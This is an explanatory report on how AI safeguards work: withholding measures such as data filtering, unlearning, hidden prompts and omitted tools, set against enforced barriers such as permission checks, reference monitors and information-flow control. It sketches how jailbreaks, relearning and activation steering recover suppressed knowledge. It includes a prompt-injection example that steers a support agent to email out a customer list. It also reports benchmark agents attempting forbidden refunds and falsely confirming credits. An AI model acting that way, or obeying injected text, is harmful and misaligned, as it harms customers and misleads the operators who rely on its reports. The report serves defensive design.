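# Withholding versus Enforcing: When Leaving Something Out Makes an AI System Safe

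## Two ways to make an AI system safer

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Many safeguards work by leaving something out. For example, developers may delete dangerous material from the text a model learns from, hide a system's instructions from its users, or never connect the model to the company's payment system. Other safeguards leave the dangerous thing in place and put a check in front of it, much as a bank's computer declines a card payment above the limit regardless of the customer's reasons.

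Leaving something out stops working as a safeguard once someone finds or rebuilds what is missing, because nothing then prevents its use. A check can fail by misclassifying a case, or because there is a way around it. The likelihood of either failure depends on how the system is built and who is trying to get past the safeguard.

### Models, prompts and tools

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Those strengths are the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that stores the model's knowledge and abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text from the internet. In pretraining, they run this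 text through the network, which predicts how each passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after mistakes. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Facts are hard to remove from the weights because programmers don't write them in one by one, so there is no single line a developer could delete.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, by training it on example answers that people have written or by reinforcing the outputs that people rate well. It can also teach a model a speciality, such as reading X-rays. Fine-tuning works equally well for removing habits, so anyone who can fine-tune a model has some chance of removing the ones its developer trained in.

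After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. On each use, the model reads some text and produces a continuation. The context window is the amount of text it can work on at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any added documents. A model that learned nothing about a certain virus during training may still answer questions about it once a user pastes a paper into the context window. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among leading AI developers, lists this among the ways around safeguards that limit a model's knowledge.

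The context window usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see. A shop might use it to set the assistant's tone and the rules on returns. Developers train models to give these instructions priority over what users write, but the system prompt is still text in the same window as everything else, and no separate mechanism makes the model obey it. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues for hard limits on what AI systems can do, concludes that system prompts are essential in practice but give no firm assurance about behaviour.

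So far the model has only produced text. To look up an order or send an email, it needs a tool, which is an outside function that a program runs at the model's request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes the procedure. The developer sends the model a list of tools, each with a name and the form its inputs must take. When the model's output contains a request for one of them, a surrounding program reads the inputs, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues. The model never runs a tool itself. The developer's program runs most tools, and Anthropic's runs a few, such as web search.

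Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, formally describe the same arrangement as three parts: the language model, a tool runner that executes calls and changes records, and a runtime that carries text between them. An agent is a model placed in such a loop and given a goal. A refund by an agent therefore begins as text (the name of a function, an order number, an amount). Money moves only if some other program acts on that text, so a program can refuse the request before it is carried out.

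Companies differ in how much of this they hand over. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or an interface for programmers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress that publishing weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. In February 2026, they put the lead of the best closed models over open-weight models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

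### A support agent that must not issue refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and has decided that only human staff may issue refunds. As in *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of such agents, the agent has a written policy to follow and a set of tools, and it can read or change the order database only through those tools.

The developer's easiest option is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent never to issue a refund. The refund tool stays connected, so the agent can still attempt a refund if the model doesn't follow the instruction. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer insisted on a refund to a different account from the one that had paid, and the model attempted it even though a rule in its system prompt forbade it. Hiding the prompt also helps a little, because a customer who can't read the rule has a harder time finding its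 exceptions.

Alternatively, the developer can leave the refund tool off the list. The model then has no description of it, and if the surrounding program has no code for refunds either, a request for one has no effect. That second condition is easy to overlook. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), who sell software of this kind, distinguish in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* between a tool that is only absent from the prompt and one that the program will not run. An agent can also do damage through what it writes, without using a tool. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains a task in which a staff member asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. A wrong reply confirms the credit anyway, which gives the customer a written promise from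 the shop even though no money has moved.

The third option is to make the payment server reject the call. The server recognises the agent's login, finds that it carries no right to issue refunds, and returns an error, regardless of what the customer wrote or whether the model misread the policy. Such a check can also be more selective than leaving out the tool, because it runs when the agent attempts the call and the details are known. The access layer in the tests by Stettler and colleagues refuses refunds above $500. Kamath and colleagues compare the account in the agent's request with the one on record for the order, and allow the refund if they match or if the money goes to a gift card. Leaving out the tool would have blocked the legitimate refunds along with the fraudulent ones.

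However, the payment server does nothing to prevent false promises. In another task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a gateway refuses the agent's message to a customer, and the agent fails if it reports that the message was posted.

### A model that should not help with dangerous biology

In the second example, the harm comes from what the model can tell people. A developer wants a general assistant that helps students and researchers with biology but does not help anyone make a biological weapon. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. What helps a model assist with vaccine development could also help someone modify a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers the main options and the known weaknesses of each.

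Data filtering happens earliest, before pretraining. The developer runs the text through keyword filters or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts documents) and discards documents about, say, weaponising pathogens. It is hard to decide how much to remove, because a broad filter also removes useful biology and a narrow one misses some dangerous material. A model may also infer some of the missing material from the harmless texts that remain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering mainly as a safeguard for open-weight models, but also describes a use for it in closed ones.

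In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it loses one body of material, the forget set, while keeping the rest, the retain set. This takes far less compute than pretraining again on cleaner data. But the knowledge may not actually be gone, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort may bring it back.

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. Every member of the Forum names this method in its safety framework, the document describing how the company will manage severe risks. The training changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying knowledge in place.

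Finally, the developer can use a separate classifier to screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block the ones it flags as dangerous. Someone may get past the classifier by breaking a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces, or by spreading the pieces over several accounts. The classifier will also block some requests from scientists with legitimate purposes.

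### Withholding measures and enforced barriers

A withholding measure is a safeguard that works because something is unavailable or unknown to the model or its user. Examples include the missing refund tool, data filtering, unlearning, and the secrecy of a hidden prompt. The instruction inside the prompt is not a withholding measure, because it works only if the model complies. Withholding measures do nothing at the moment of an attempt. Their protection depends entirely on the absence, so it matters a great deal whether the thing is gone, still in the weights but hard to bring out, or only out of sight.

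An enforced barrier is a mechanism outside the party it restrains that checks each attempt and can refuse it. The payment server and the screening classifier are both enforced barriers, but the server is firmer. It looks up a permission or compares an amount with a limit, and gets the same answer every time. The classifier estimates whether a passage is dangerous and will sometimes be wrong, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues reserve the word "deterministic" for some system-level controls and describe classifier screens as probabilistic.

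Refusal training neither withholds nor enforces. The knowledge is still in the weights, and everybody may know that it is there. The model does examine each request and can turn it down, but this check happens inside the model that needs restraining. A prompt that misleads the model also misleads the check, and fine-tuning that changes the model's habits also changes its refusals. The sentence about refunds in the shop's system prompt has the same weakness. Refusals are still an inexpensive way to deal with many plain requests, and they leave the model's useful knowledge of biology intact, but they have to be counted separately from withholding and enforcing.

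The two examples also differ in whether a check outside the model can be bypassed. A refund has to pass through a server that the shop owns, whichever model requests it and whoever runs that model. Dangerous advice is complete as soon as the model produces the text, so a screen protects only while the developer controls the computer running the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on the day of release, so what the weights do not contain becomes much more important.

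### Whom a safeguard faces

A safeguard that stops one person may do nothing about another, so any claim that a safeguard works should specify which party it works against. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of model access, from a chat window to a full download, and most of the parties below correspond to a step on it.

- An ordinary user asks for things directly and makes no effort to get around a refusal. Trouble here is mostly accidental, as with a customer who sincerely believes that the shop owes a refund.
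- A determined user has the same access and more patience. Such people rephrase the request, put it in cipher or in a rarely used language, or split it into steps (the usual word for tricks that defeat a model's refusals is "jailbreak"). They can also supply missing knowledge themselves by pasting it into the context window.
- A customer who can fine-tune sends training examples to the provider and gets the use of an altered model. This customer changes weights without ever holding them. The provider still runs the model, so its screens can stay in place.
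- Someone who holds the weights has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed one. That person can retrain the model, delete the screening program and make any number of attempts with nobody watching.
- The model itself is a party when it acts as an agent. No ill will is necessary. An agent that is trying to complete a task may request whatever call seems to lead there, and other people's text can steer it: in one support ticket in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer has left a comment claiming that a staff member already agreed to a full refund.

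These parties can work together, knowingly or not. The customer who planted that comment is a determined user acting through the agent. More access also doesn't always give someone more power to cause harm. A thief with a complete copy of the support agent's weights is no closer to a refund, because the payment server does not depend on them. But if the thief copies the biology model, they get everything it knows.

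A guarantee here means that the party cannot reach the harmful result, whatever it tries with the access it has. A weaker safeguard makes the result less likely or harder to achieve. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making it harder is worthwhile in itself, since most realistic attackers have limited resources. But a developer who mistakes added difficulty for a guarantee will leave out other protections the system needs. The question for each withholding measure is therefore whether it provides a guarantee, under what conditions, and against which of these five parties.

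## Hidden, suppressed, removed or blocked

When a developer announces that a chatbot can no longer explain how to grow a certain pathogen, the explanation may be hidden, suppressed, removed or blocked. If it is hidden, it is in a file that users have not found. If it is suppressed, it is still in the model's weights, but the model declines to give it or answers badly. If it is removed, the weights contain nothing about it. If it is blocked, a screening program catches the answer before it reaches the user. An ordinary user can't tell these cases apart, but an attacker would have to do something different in each.

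- Secrecy means that the thing exists and would work for anyone who found it. People lack only the knowledge that it is there, or of where it is.
- Suppression means that the knowledge or ability is still in the model's weights, but the model does not readily produce it.
- Removal means that the weights do not contain the knowledge, because a developer took it out or never put it in. For a tool, it means that no program within the agent's reach will run it.
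- Blocking means that an enforced barrier stands between the thing and whoever wants it. The thing itself may be in working order and known to everybody.

These words describe the state the knowledge ends up in, whatever the developer intended. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it. It also discusses findings that many of the methods meant for removal may work like suppression in practice. So a method's name is not enough to tell which state it leaves the knowledge in.

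### Keys, locks and missing doors

Some cases are hard to classify because they look like blocking but depend on secrecy. A locked house with the key under the mat has a real lock, but anyone who lifts the mat can open it, so the house is only as safe as the hiding place. A shop makes the same mistake if it writes a discount code into its assistant's system prompt, tells the model to keep the code secret, and lets the checkout accept it from anyone. The checkout does check each attempt, but only for the code hidden in the prompt.

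If the owner keeps the key in a pocket, the same door is a case of blocking. A burglar who knows the make of the lock and how it works still has to pick it, break it or go around it. The lock also depends on a secret, the shape of the key, so the two cases differ in how much depends on the secret, how easily someone can find it, and how easily the owner can replace it.

A capability that a model never learned counts as removed. There is no safeguard to bypass and no hidden capability to uncover. But its absence doesn't stop anyone who can train the model further from adding it, and the model may have another way to reach the same result.

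When a model knows an answer but will not give it, the knowledge is suppressed. The refusal is part of the model itself, so it is not a barrier, though it resembles a lock. Ren and colleagues count training a model to reply "I don't know" as suppression, along with training it on wrong answers and redirecting its internal activity towards noise.

Researchers do not use these words uniformly. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, count a filter on a model's outputs as a form of suppression. The filter is better called a barrier, because it fails differently from suppression. Someone who downloads the model avoids the filter, which stays on the company's server, whereas suppression can be undone by fine-tuning.

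### A formal test of removal

The usual definition of removal compares the altered model with one that never saw the material. Ren and colleagues define the ideal as a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. The closer the unlearned model's output probabilities are to the ideal model's, the better the unlearning. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers call this retraining the "gold standard". Retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, and it removes only the documents that somebody identified. Comparing outputs can also miss retained knowledge, because two models can respond alike to every question on a test while one of them still has the answers in its weights.

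Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by the weights themselves. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Written out for any two quantities X and Y,

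I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left after seeing X. If the mutual information is zero, X is no help at all in predicting Y.

Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but a thought experiment can treat the date as uncertain by comparing two worlds. The founding took place in 1948 in one world and 1949 in the other, and each world's training text reports the year that is true there. A developer in each world trains a model and then applies the same unlearning procedure. An examiner receives the finished weights from one of the worlds, picked by a coin toss, and has to work out which world they came from. Training involves chance, so the weights would differ between any two runs, which the definition allows. It only requires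 that nothing in the weights depends predictably on the year.

Before looking, the examiner has one bit of uncertainty. If the developer skipped the unlearning, the examiner can ask the model for the year and no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. After complete removal, the weights don't reduce the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In an intermediate case, the examiner finds a way to read the weights that gives the right year nine times out of ten in either world. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights still hold at least 0.53 bits about the founding date.

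The definition gives sensible results in some awkward cases. A model that refuses to discuss the WHO may have a full bit of information in its weights, even though its replies reveal nothing. A model that reliably picks the wrong one of two years scores zero on a quiz but reveals the answer completely, because the examiner can simply choose the other year. An unlearning procedure that specifically makes "1948" less likely can leave a trace in the weights that identifies that year.

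Deeb and Roger restrict the test to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anybody with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that knowledge. Related facts cause the same problem. If the training text also gives the date of the organisation's fiftieth anniversary, a model that had lost every sentence about the founding would still be able to work out the founding year from that date, and it would fail the test because of a fact nobody asked the developer to delete.

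This restriction confines the test to isolated facts, but much of what makes a model dangerous is skill. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method can't assess, for example, whether a model has unlearned how to write code, because one coding skill helps with others.

Researchers also can't directly calculate I(U(θ); Y) for a real model, because they would have to consider every possible way of reading billions of numbers. Instead, they attack the model to try to recover the information. A successful attack proves that the information was there, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because a better attack might exist. Deeb and Roger say their own attack could miss facts if a method had hidden each one in a different part of the network. Siddiqui and colleagues list certifying the absence of a capability as an open problem.

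### Information that nobody can use

The test is stricter than safety needs in one respect. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because the plans determine their content, but an interceptor who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Because mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information, the paper proposes a measure that counts only what an observer with limited computing power can extract, and that becomes ordinary mutual information when the limits are lifted.

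This gives a more exact description of suppression. The weights hold a lot of information about the answer, but a given party can extract only a little of it, and how much depends on the party's access.

Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, since making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient. They still prefer to aim for it because people have repeatedly overestimated how hard the knowledge was to reach. I(U(θ); Y) = 0 would hold even against attacks not yet invented, whereas a claim about difficulty covers only known attacks. Encryption is unusual because cryptographers have studied for decades how much work it takes to break a cipher. No comparable body of knowledge exists for suppressed facts in a neural network.

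Research so far suggests that suppression is often shallow. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which builds an internal representation of the text, and a decoder, which turns that representation into words. Unlearning can make the decoder insensitive to a topic, so the output reveals almost nothing about it. But the amount of information in the internal representation depends only on the backbone, and the paper derives a lower limit for it that stays above zero whatever the decoder does. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found something similar in experiments with five languages. Unlearning mostly changed the later layers of the network, and a single adjustment to the model's internal activity while it was running brought back much of what it had supposedly forgotten.

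Auditors can use the same mathematics to compare a model before and after unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) splits the information about a target into the part found only in the original model's representations and the part that both models share. It calls the shared part residual knowledge, and treats a value near zero as grounds for confidence in the unlearning. This is better evidence than the model's answers to test questions, but it covers only the targets that the auditor chose to measure.

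### The old argument against relying on secrecy

The case against depending on a hidden design is older than computers. *La cryptographie militaire*, published in 1883 by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, set out six requirements for a military cipher. One is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the physical part of the system, such as the tables, code dictionaries and machines needed to use it, and not to the key. His reason was that an army has to give these things to many officers, and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle where one of them fights. He mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to accept only a method that military schools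 could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

The key must still be kept secret, but it is a much better secret than a code dictionary because an officer can memorise it and the correspondents can change it. Replacing every code dictionary in the middle of a war is hopeless. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that users could change the key, but warned against counting on them to manage it during a long campaign. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated Kerckhoffs' assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes that any secret is a place where a system may break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

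Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computing in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under the name of open design. A protection mechanism should depend on attackers not having particular keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on their not knowing how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder added that outsiders can then review the mechanism without weakening it, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret anyway. Another of the paper's principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access.

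The support agent's login to the payment server is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the shop can cancel it and issue another within minutes. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't qualify, because the developer can't replace it once it gets out. Publishing a model's weights makes matters worse, since it gives the other side the entire system and leaves the developer no key to hold back. Only the difficulty of extraction then protects any knowledge that remains in the weights.

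Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, which is useful even if it guarantees nothing, but the attacker has to succeed only once. Some experts of Kerckhoffs's day argued that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, because military orders don't matter for longer than that. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay valuable for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read all the later ones in the same key. Similarly, the first person to extract a hidden prompt or find a jailbreak can post it online for everyone else.

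Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* argues that secrecy works much less well if attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt. They can do this to firewalls and mass-market software, but usually not to military defences. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a comment on Swire's paper, restates his view that secrecy makes more sense where probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. A public chatbot is closer to a firewall, because each question costs almost nothing and the answer often shows how to improve the next one. A provider can make probing harder by closing suspicious accounts, but this doesn't stop someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because they don't need an account.

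None of this obliges a shop to publish its refund rules. Open design only requires that the money stays safe if the rules leak.

### When an omission is a guarantee

If secrecy and suppression can only make an attack harder, we still need to explain when leaving something out does more than that. The following argument is original to this report, although several of the works named here supply the cases that make each premise necessary.

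Leaving a thing out guarantees that a party cannot use a system to cause a particular harm if all of these hold:

1. The thing is absent from everything in the system that the party can reach, and not merely hidden or suppressed.
2. Nobody concerned can supply it again.
3. Neither the party nor the system can work it out from what remains.
4. The harm requires it.

If the harm requires the thing, whoever causes the harm must get it somehow. Either it was already in the system, somebody brings it in, or somebody derives it from what is there. The conclusion follows because the first three premises each rule out one of these sources. If one of those premises is false, the corresponding source is open.

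Current unlearning methods fail to remove facts from a model's weights. Deeb and Roger retrained several unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost. Accuracy on other, unrelated facts that should also have been lost returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

Even after knowledge has been perfectly removed, a user can supply it again by pasting it into the context window. Bogen and colleagues use an existing term for this, "ununlearning". The person who restores what was missing may mean no harm. For example, a shop that has disconnected its refund tool loses the guarantee when a well-meaning employee reconnects it for a busy weekend. The premise therefore covers everybody concerned, including the developer's own staff.

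A system can work out missing information from what remains. The image generator CommonCanvas can draw Mickey Mouse when asked, even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, according to Bogen and colleagues. Some people's personal photographs in the data happened to show the character. A language model that has lost the name of someone's grandmother can recover it by reasoning if it still has information on who the person's father is and who the father's mother was.

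*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method for closing such routes. The method maps the facts from which a model could reconstruct the target, then looks for a minimal set of links to cut so that no path to the target is left. This produces deeper forgetting, but the method can only cut the paths it finds. For a topic as broad as virology, those paths also run through much of the ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep.

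Sometimes the harm doesn't depend on what was left out. The support agent with no tool for issuing credit could still promise a customer credit in writing. A developer might remove all knowledge of computer viruses from a model to prevent cybercrime, but a fraudster could still use it to write a polite, convincing email asking an accounts department to change a supplier's bank details. Bogen and colleagues point out that people can put harmless-looking outputs to harmful uses, and that no change to the model can account for all of those uses.

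A model can behave as if it had been trained from scratch without the forget set and still be open to attack. It may satisfy only the premise about absence, and may not satisfy even that if the remaining data contains the same knowledge in documents that nobody flagged. An adversary with the weights can train the missing material back in, and one with only a chat window can paste it into the conversation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) is therefore wrong to equate this behaviour, which it defines as true forgetting, with a defence that holds against every class of adversary, including those who have the weights.

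As in any guarantee, "cannot" in these premises means cannot with the access and resources the party has. An absolute reading would rule out every guarantee about knowledge, because somebody with unlimited time could rediscover most of biology from first principles. Kerckhoffs made the same allowance when he asked for a cipher that was indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Because a guarantee depends on the party's resources, it can expire. If last year's model could not work out the missing steps, its successor may be able to, even if the developer filters the training data in the same way.

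The premises are much easier to check when the thing withheld is a tool than when it is knowledge. The shop can read its own program to confirm that it contains no code for refunds. It can also list who can reconnect the tool and check whether some combination of the remaining tools, such as editing an order's price after payment, amounts to a refund. These are finite jobs, and the shop controls most of what it has to inspect. The developer of the biology model has no accepted way to certify that the weights lack a piece of knowledge, and whether a user can supply it depends on every library and website the user can reach.

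## What makes a barrier binding

A barrier protects little better than a written instruction if someone can skip, edit or confuse the check that enforces it. Computer scientists worked out the conditions for a reliable check in the 1970s. They were dealing with programs that had a legitimate place inside a system but might try to do things they had no permission for. An AI agent is in a similar position.

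### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, which did nothing about a malicious user who had every right to log in and run programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether the user behind it has permission, and refuses if not. The permissions form a table called an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. A small one for the online shop could look like this:

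| | Order records | Customer list | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | read | no access |
| Human staff | read and change | read and change | issue |

Anderson required three things of the checking mechanism. It must run on every attempt. If the payment server checks each refund but an old stock-control program can also write refunds into the accounts, anyone who can use that program can bypass the server. The programs and people it restrains must not be able to change it, which rules out storing the agent's permissions in a file the agent can edit. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it meets the other two requirements.

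A Honeywell computer of the period shows how a real check can fall short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the check for most of the operating system's code when it ran on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself counts as the check during that time, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, and nobody could verify all of it.

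The size requirement is the hardest for AI safeguards to meet. A few lines of code that compare a refund with a limit are easy to verify. A screening classifier may check every message and be safe from tampering, but it is a neural network, and nobody can work out from its weights exactly which messages it will let through.

Developers often offer test results instead of verification. Anderson was sceptical of this. He argued that a team of experts hired to break into a system can reveal flaws, but if the team fails, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so much on who was on the team. No known team had failed at the time. Anderson's argument is right if the aim is a guarantee. But a month of failed attacks on a screen gives some idea of how hard it is for people of similar skill to get through, which is useful as long as nobody treats it as proof.

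### Rules for deciding what to allow

Complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's name for checking every access, applies during start-up, repairs and shutdown as well as in normal use. It also calls for skepticism about reusing the results of earlier checks. A payment server might save time by storing this morning's approval of the agent's login, but if the shop cancels the login at noon, the server has to delete the stored approval.

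Complete mediation needs a reliable way to tell who is behind each request, which is hard with agents. The payment server receives the agent's login no matter who persuaded the agent to make the call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a system in which the model proposes actions and a host program authorises them. It lists this problem among the threats under its traditional name, the confused deputy. The deputy has real authority and uses it for someone who has none. A shop can reduce the risk by making the server also check which customer is logged in, so that the agent can open only that customer's orders.

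Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to deny by default, which means starting with no access and listing what to permit. The argument is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the shop forgets to permit something the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody complains. But if the shop lists what to forbid and forgets an item, nothing looks wrong until someone exploits the gap. Screening classifiers have to take this riskier approach, letting through whatever they don't flag as dangerous, because nobody could list every harmless question people might ask a general assistant.

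Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage when something else fails. An agent that can read orders but not delete them will leave the records intact even if a customer deceives it. Least privilege also shortens the list of programs to inspect when a permission turns out to be dangerous.

### One request under deterministic checks

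Deterministic checks, which apply a fixed rule, come in several kinds. To see what each kind guarantees, suppose a manager asks the shop's agent to email her a summary of the day's complaints. One complaint contains an instruction for the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The model follows the instruction and issues a request to send the email.

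With **a permission check**, the mail server accepts messages from the agent's login only if the recipient is on a list of staff addresses. It rejects the message to the outside address because that address isn't on the list. This guarantees that no message from this login leaves through this server for an address off the list, whatever the complaint said and whichever model the shop uses. The check doesn't restrict what the agent sends to permitted addresses, so the agent could still send the manager a false summary or send the customer list to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

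**Network isolation** lets the computer running the agent connect only to the shop's own servers, so any program's attempt to reach another machine fails. This also blocks routes that nobody considered when drawing up the tool list, such as requesting a web page whose address contains customer data. However, it stops the agent from looking up a parcel on the courier's website. The shop's mail server also still needs its own check, because the agent can reach it and it sends messages outside.

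**Information-flow control.** The first two checks look at where a message is going. Information-flow control also tracks where its contents came from and what led the agent to send them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Derived data inherits these restrictions, so anything derived from an untrusted text is untrusted, and anything derived from two documents is open only to people who may read both. Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it came from trusted material. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it.

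In the simplest version, every action the model requests after the complaint enters the conversation counts as untrusted. The program blocks the email to the outside address, but it also blocks the summary the manager wanted. FIDES avoids this by hiding the complaints from the main model, which receives only a placeholder such as "complaints_1". A second model, which has no tools, summarizes the complaints, and the program stores the summary behind another placeholder. The main model then directs the program to send that item to the manager. The policy allows the email because the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are based on the manager's request. The planted line may spoil the summary, but it can't change who receives it.

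FIDES guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to anyone not allowed to read it, but people can still draw conclusions from the agent's behaviour. If the agent opens a public web page only when a customer is behind on payments, whoever runs that page learns something about the customer without receiving any data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in office tasks. The protection came from the policy checks, since attacks succeeded against every design in the comparison, including FIDES, when the checks were switched off.

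CaMeL is an earlier, widely discussed design along similar lines. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as separating the sequence of actions from the data and restricting how outside data can influence the agent. One model plans from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted material. A special-purpose interpreter carries out the plan and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. This is slow. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured CaMeL's running-time overhead at 12.95× on a subset of tasks, compared with 1.63× for their own system.

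ToolFence mainly addresses attacks that misuse a permitted tool. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, and a planted message supplies a different account number. The tool and the amount are both right, so checking them would not stop the payment. ToolFence's monitor also checks that the account number came from the bill the user named. In one set of tests on AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2 percentage points. But a language model writes the permissions from the user's request, and another can add missing ones during the task. The monitor therefore guarantees only that calls stay within the permissions those models have granted, not that every attack will fail as it did in the tests.

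### A proved guarantee and its conditions

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) goes further and proves a guarantee, using software to check every step of the proof. The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any secrets that they couldn't tell apart using the imaginary one. If the manager's assistant is supposed to send her free hours to anyone who requests a meeting, obeying an injected instruction to send those hours reveals nothing new, but obeying one to send a password reset code reveals something the imaginary agent would have kept secret.

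The main theorem covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool a planted instruction could call, and does so when the agent first reads untrusted text. With this monitor, the agent is secure in this sense whatever plan it follows. Timing is crucial because if the agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, the planted instruction can act between the last two steps. Waiting until just before the agent reads the secret isn't early enough either, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session.

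The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. All tool calls and all untrusted text must also pass through the monitor, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent with a browser that the monitor doesn't control. It also doesn't cover agents that make up their plans as they go along, as many agents in use do. The proof is only about leaks, so it doesn't rule out an agent obeying a planted instruction to delete the order records.

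This kind of security can make an agent less useful. An agent that loses its email tool when it reads a complaint can't email a reply. As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses every call would also pass the test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### The same request under a statistical screen

Now suppose the shop relies on a classifier that scores each complaint for how much it resembles an attack, and blocks any that score above a threshold before the agent reads them. A crude instruction to ignore all previous rules will probably score high, but a line that looks like a routine note from head office may not. The classifier guarantees nothing about this particular complaint. The developer knows only how many attacks it missed in a test, and that figure applies to attacks like the ones tested.

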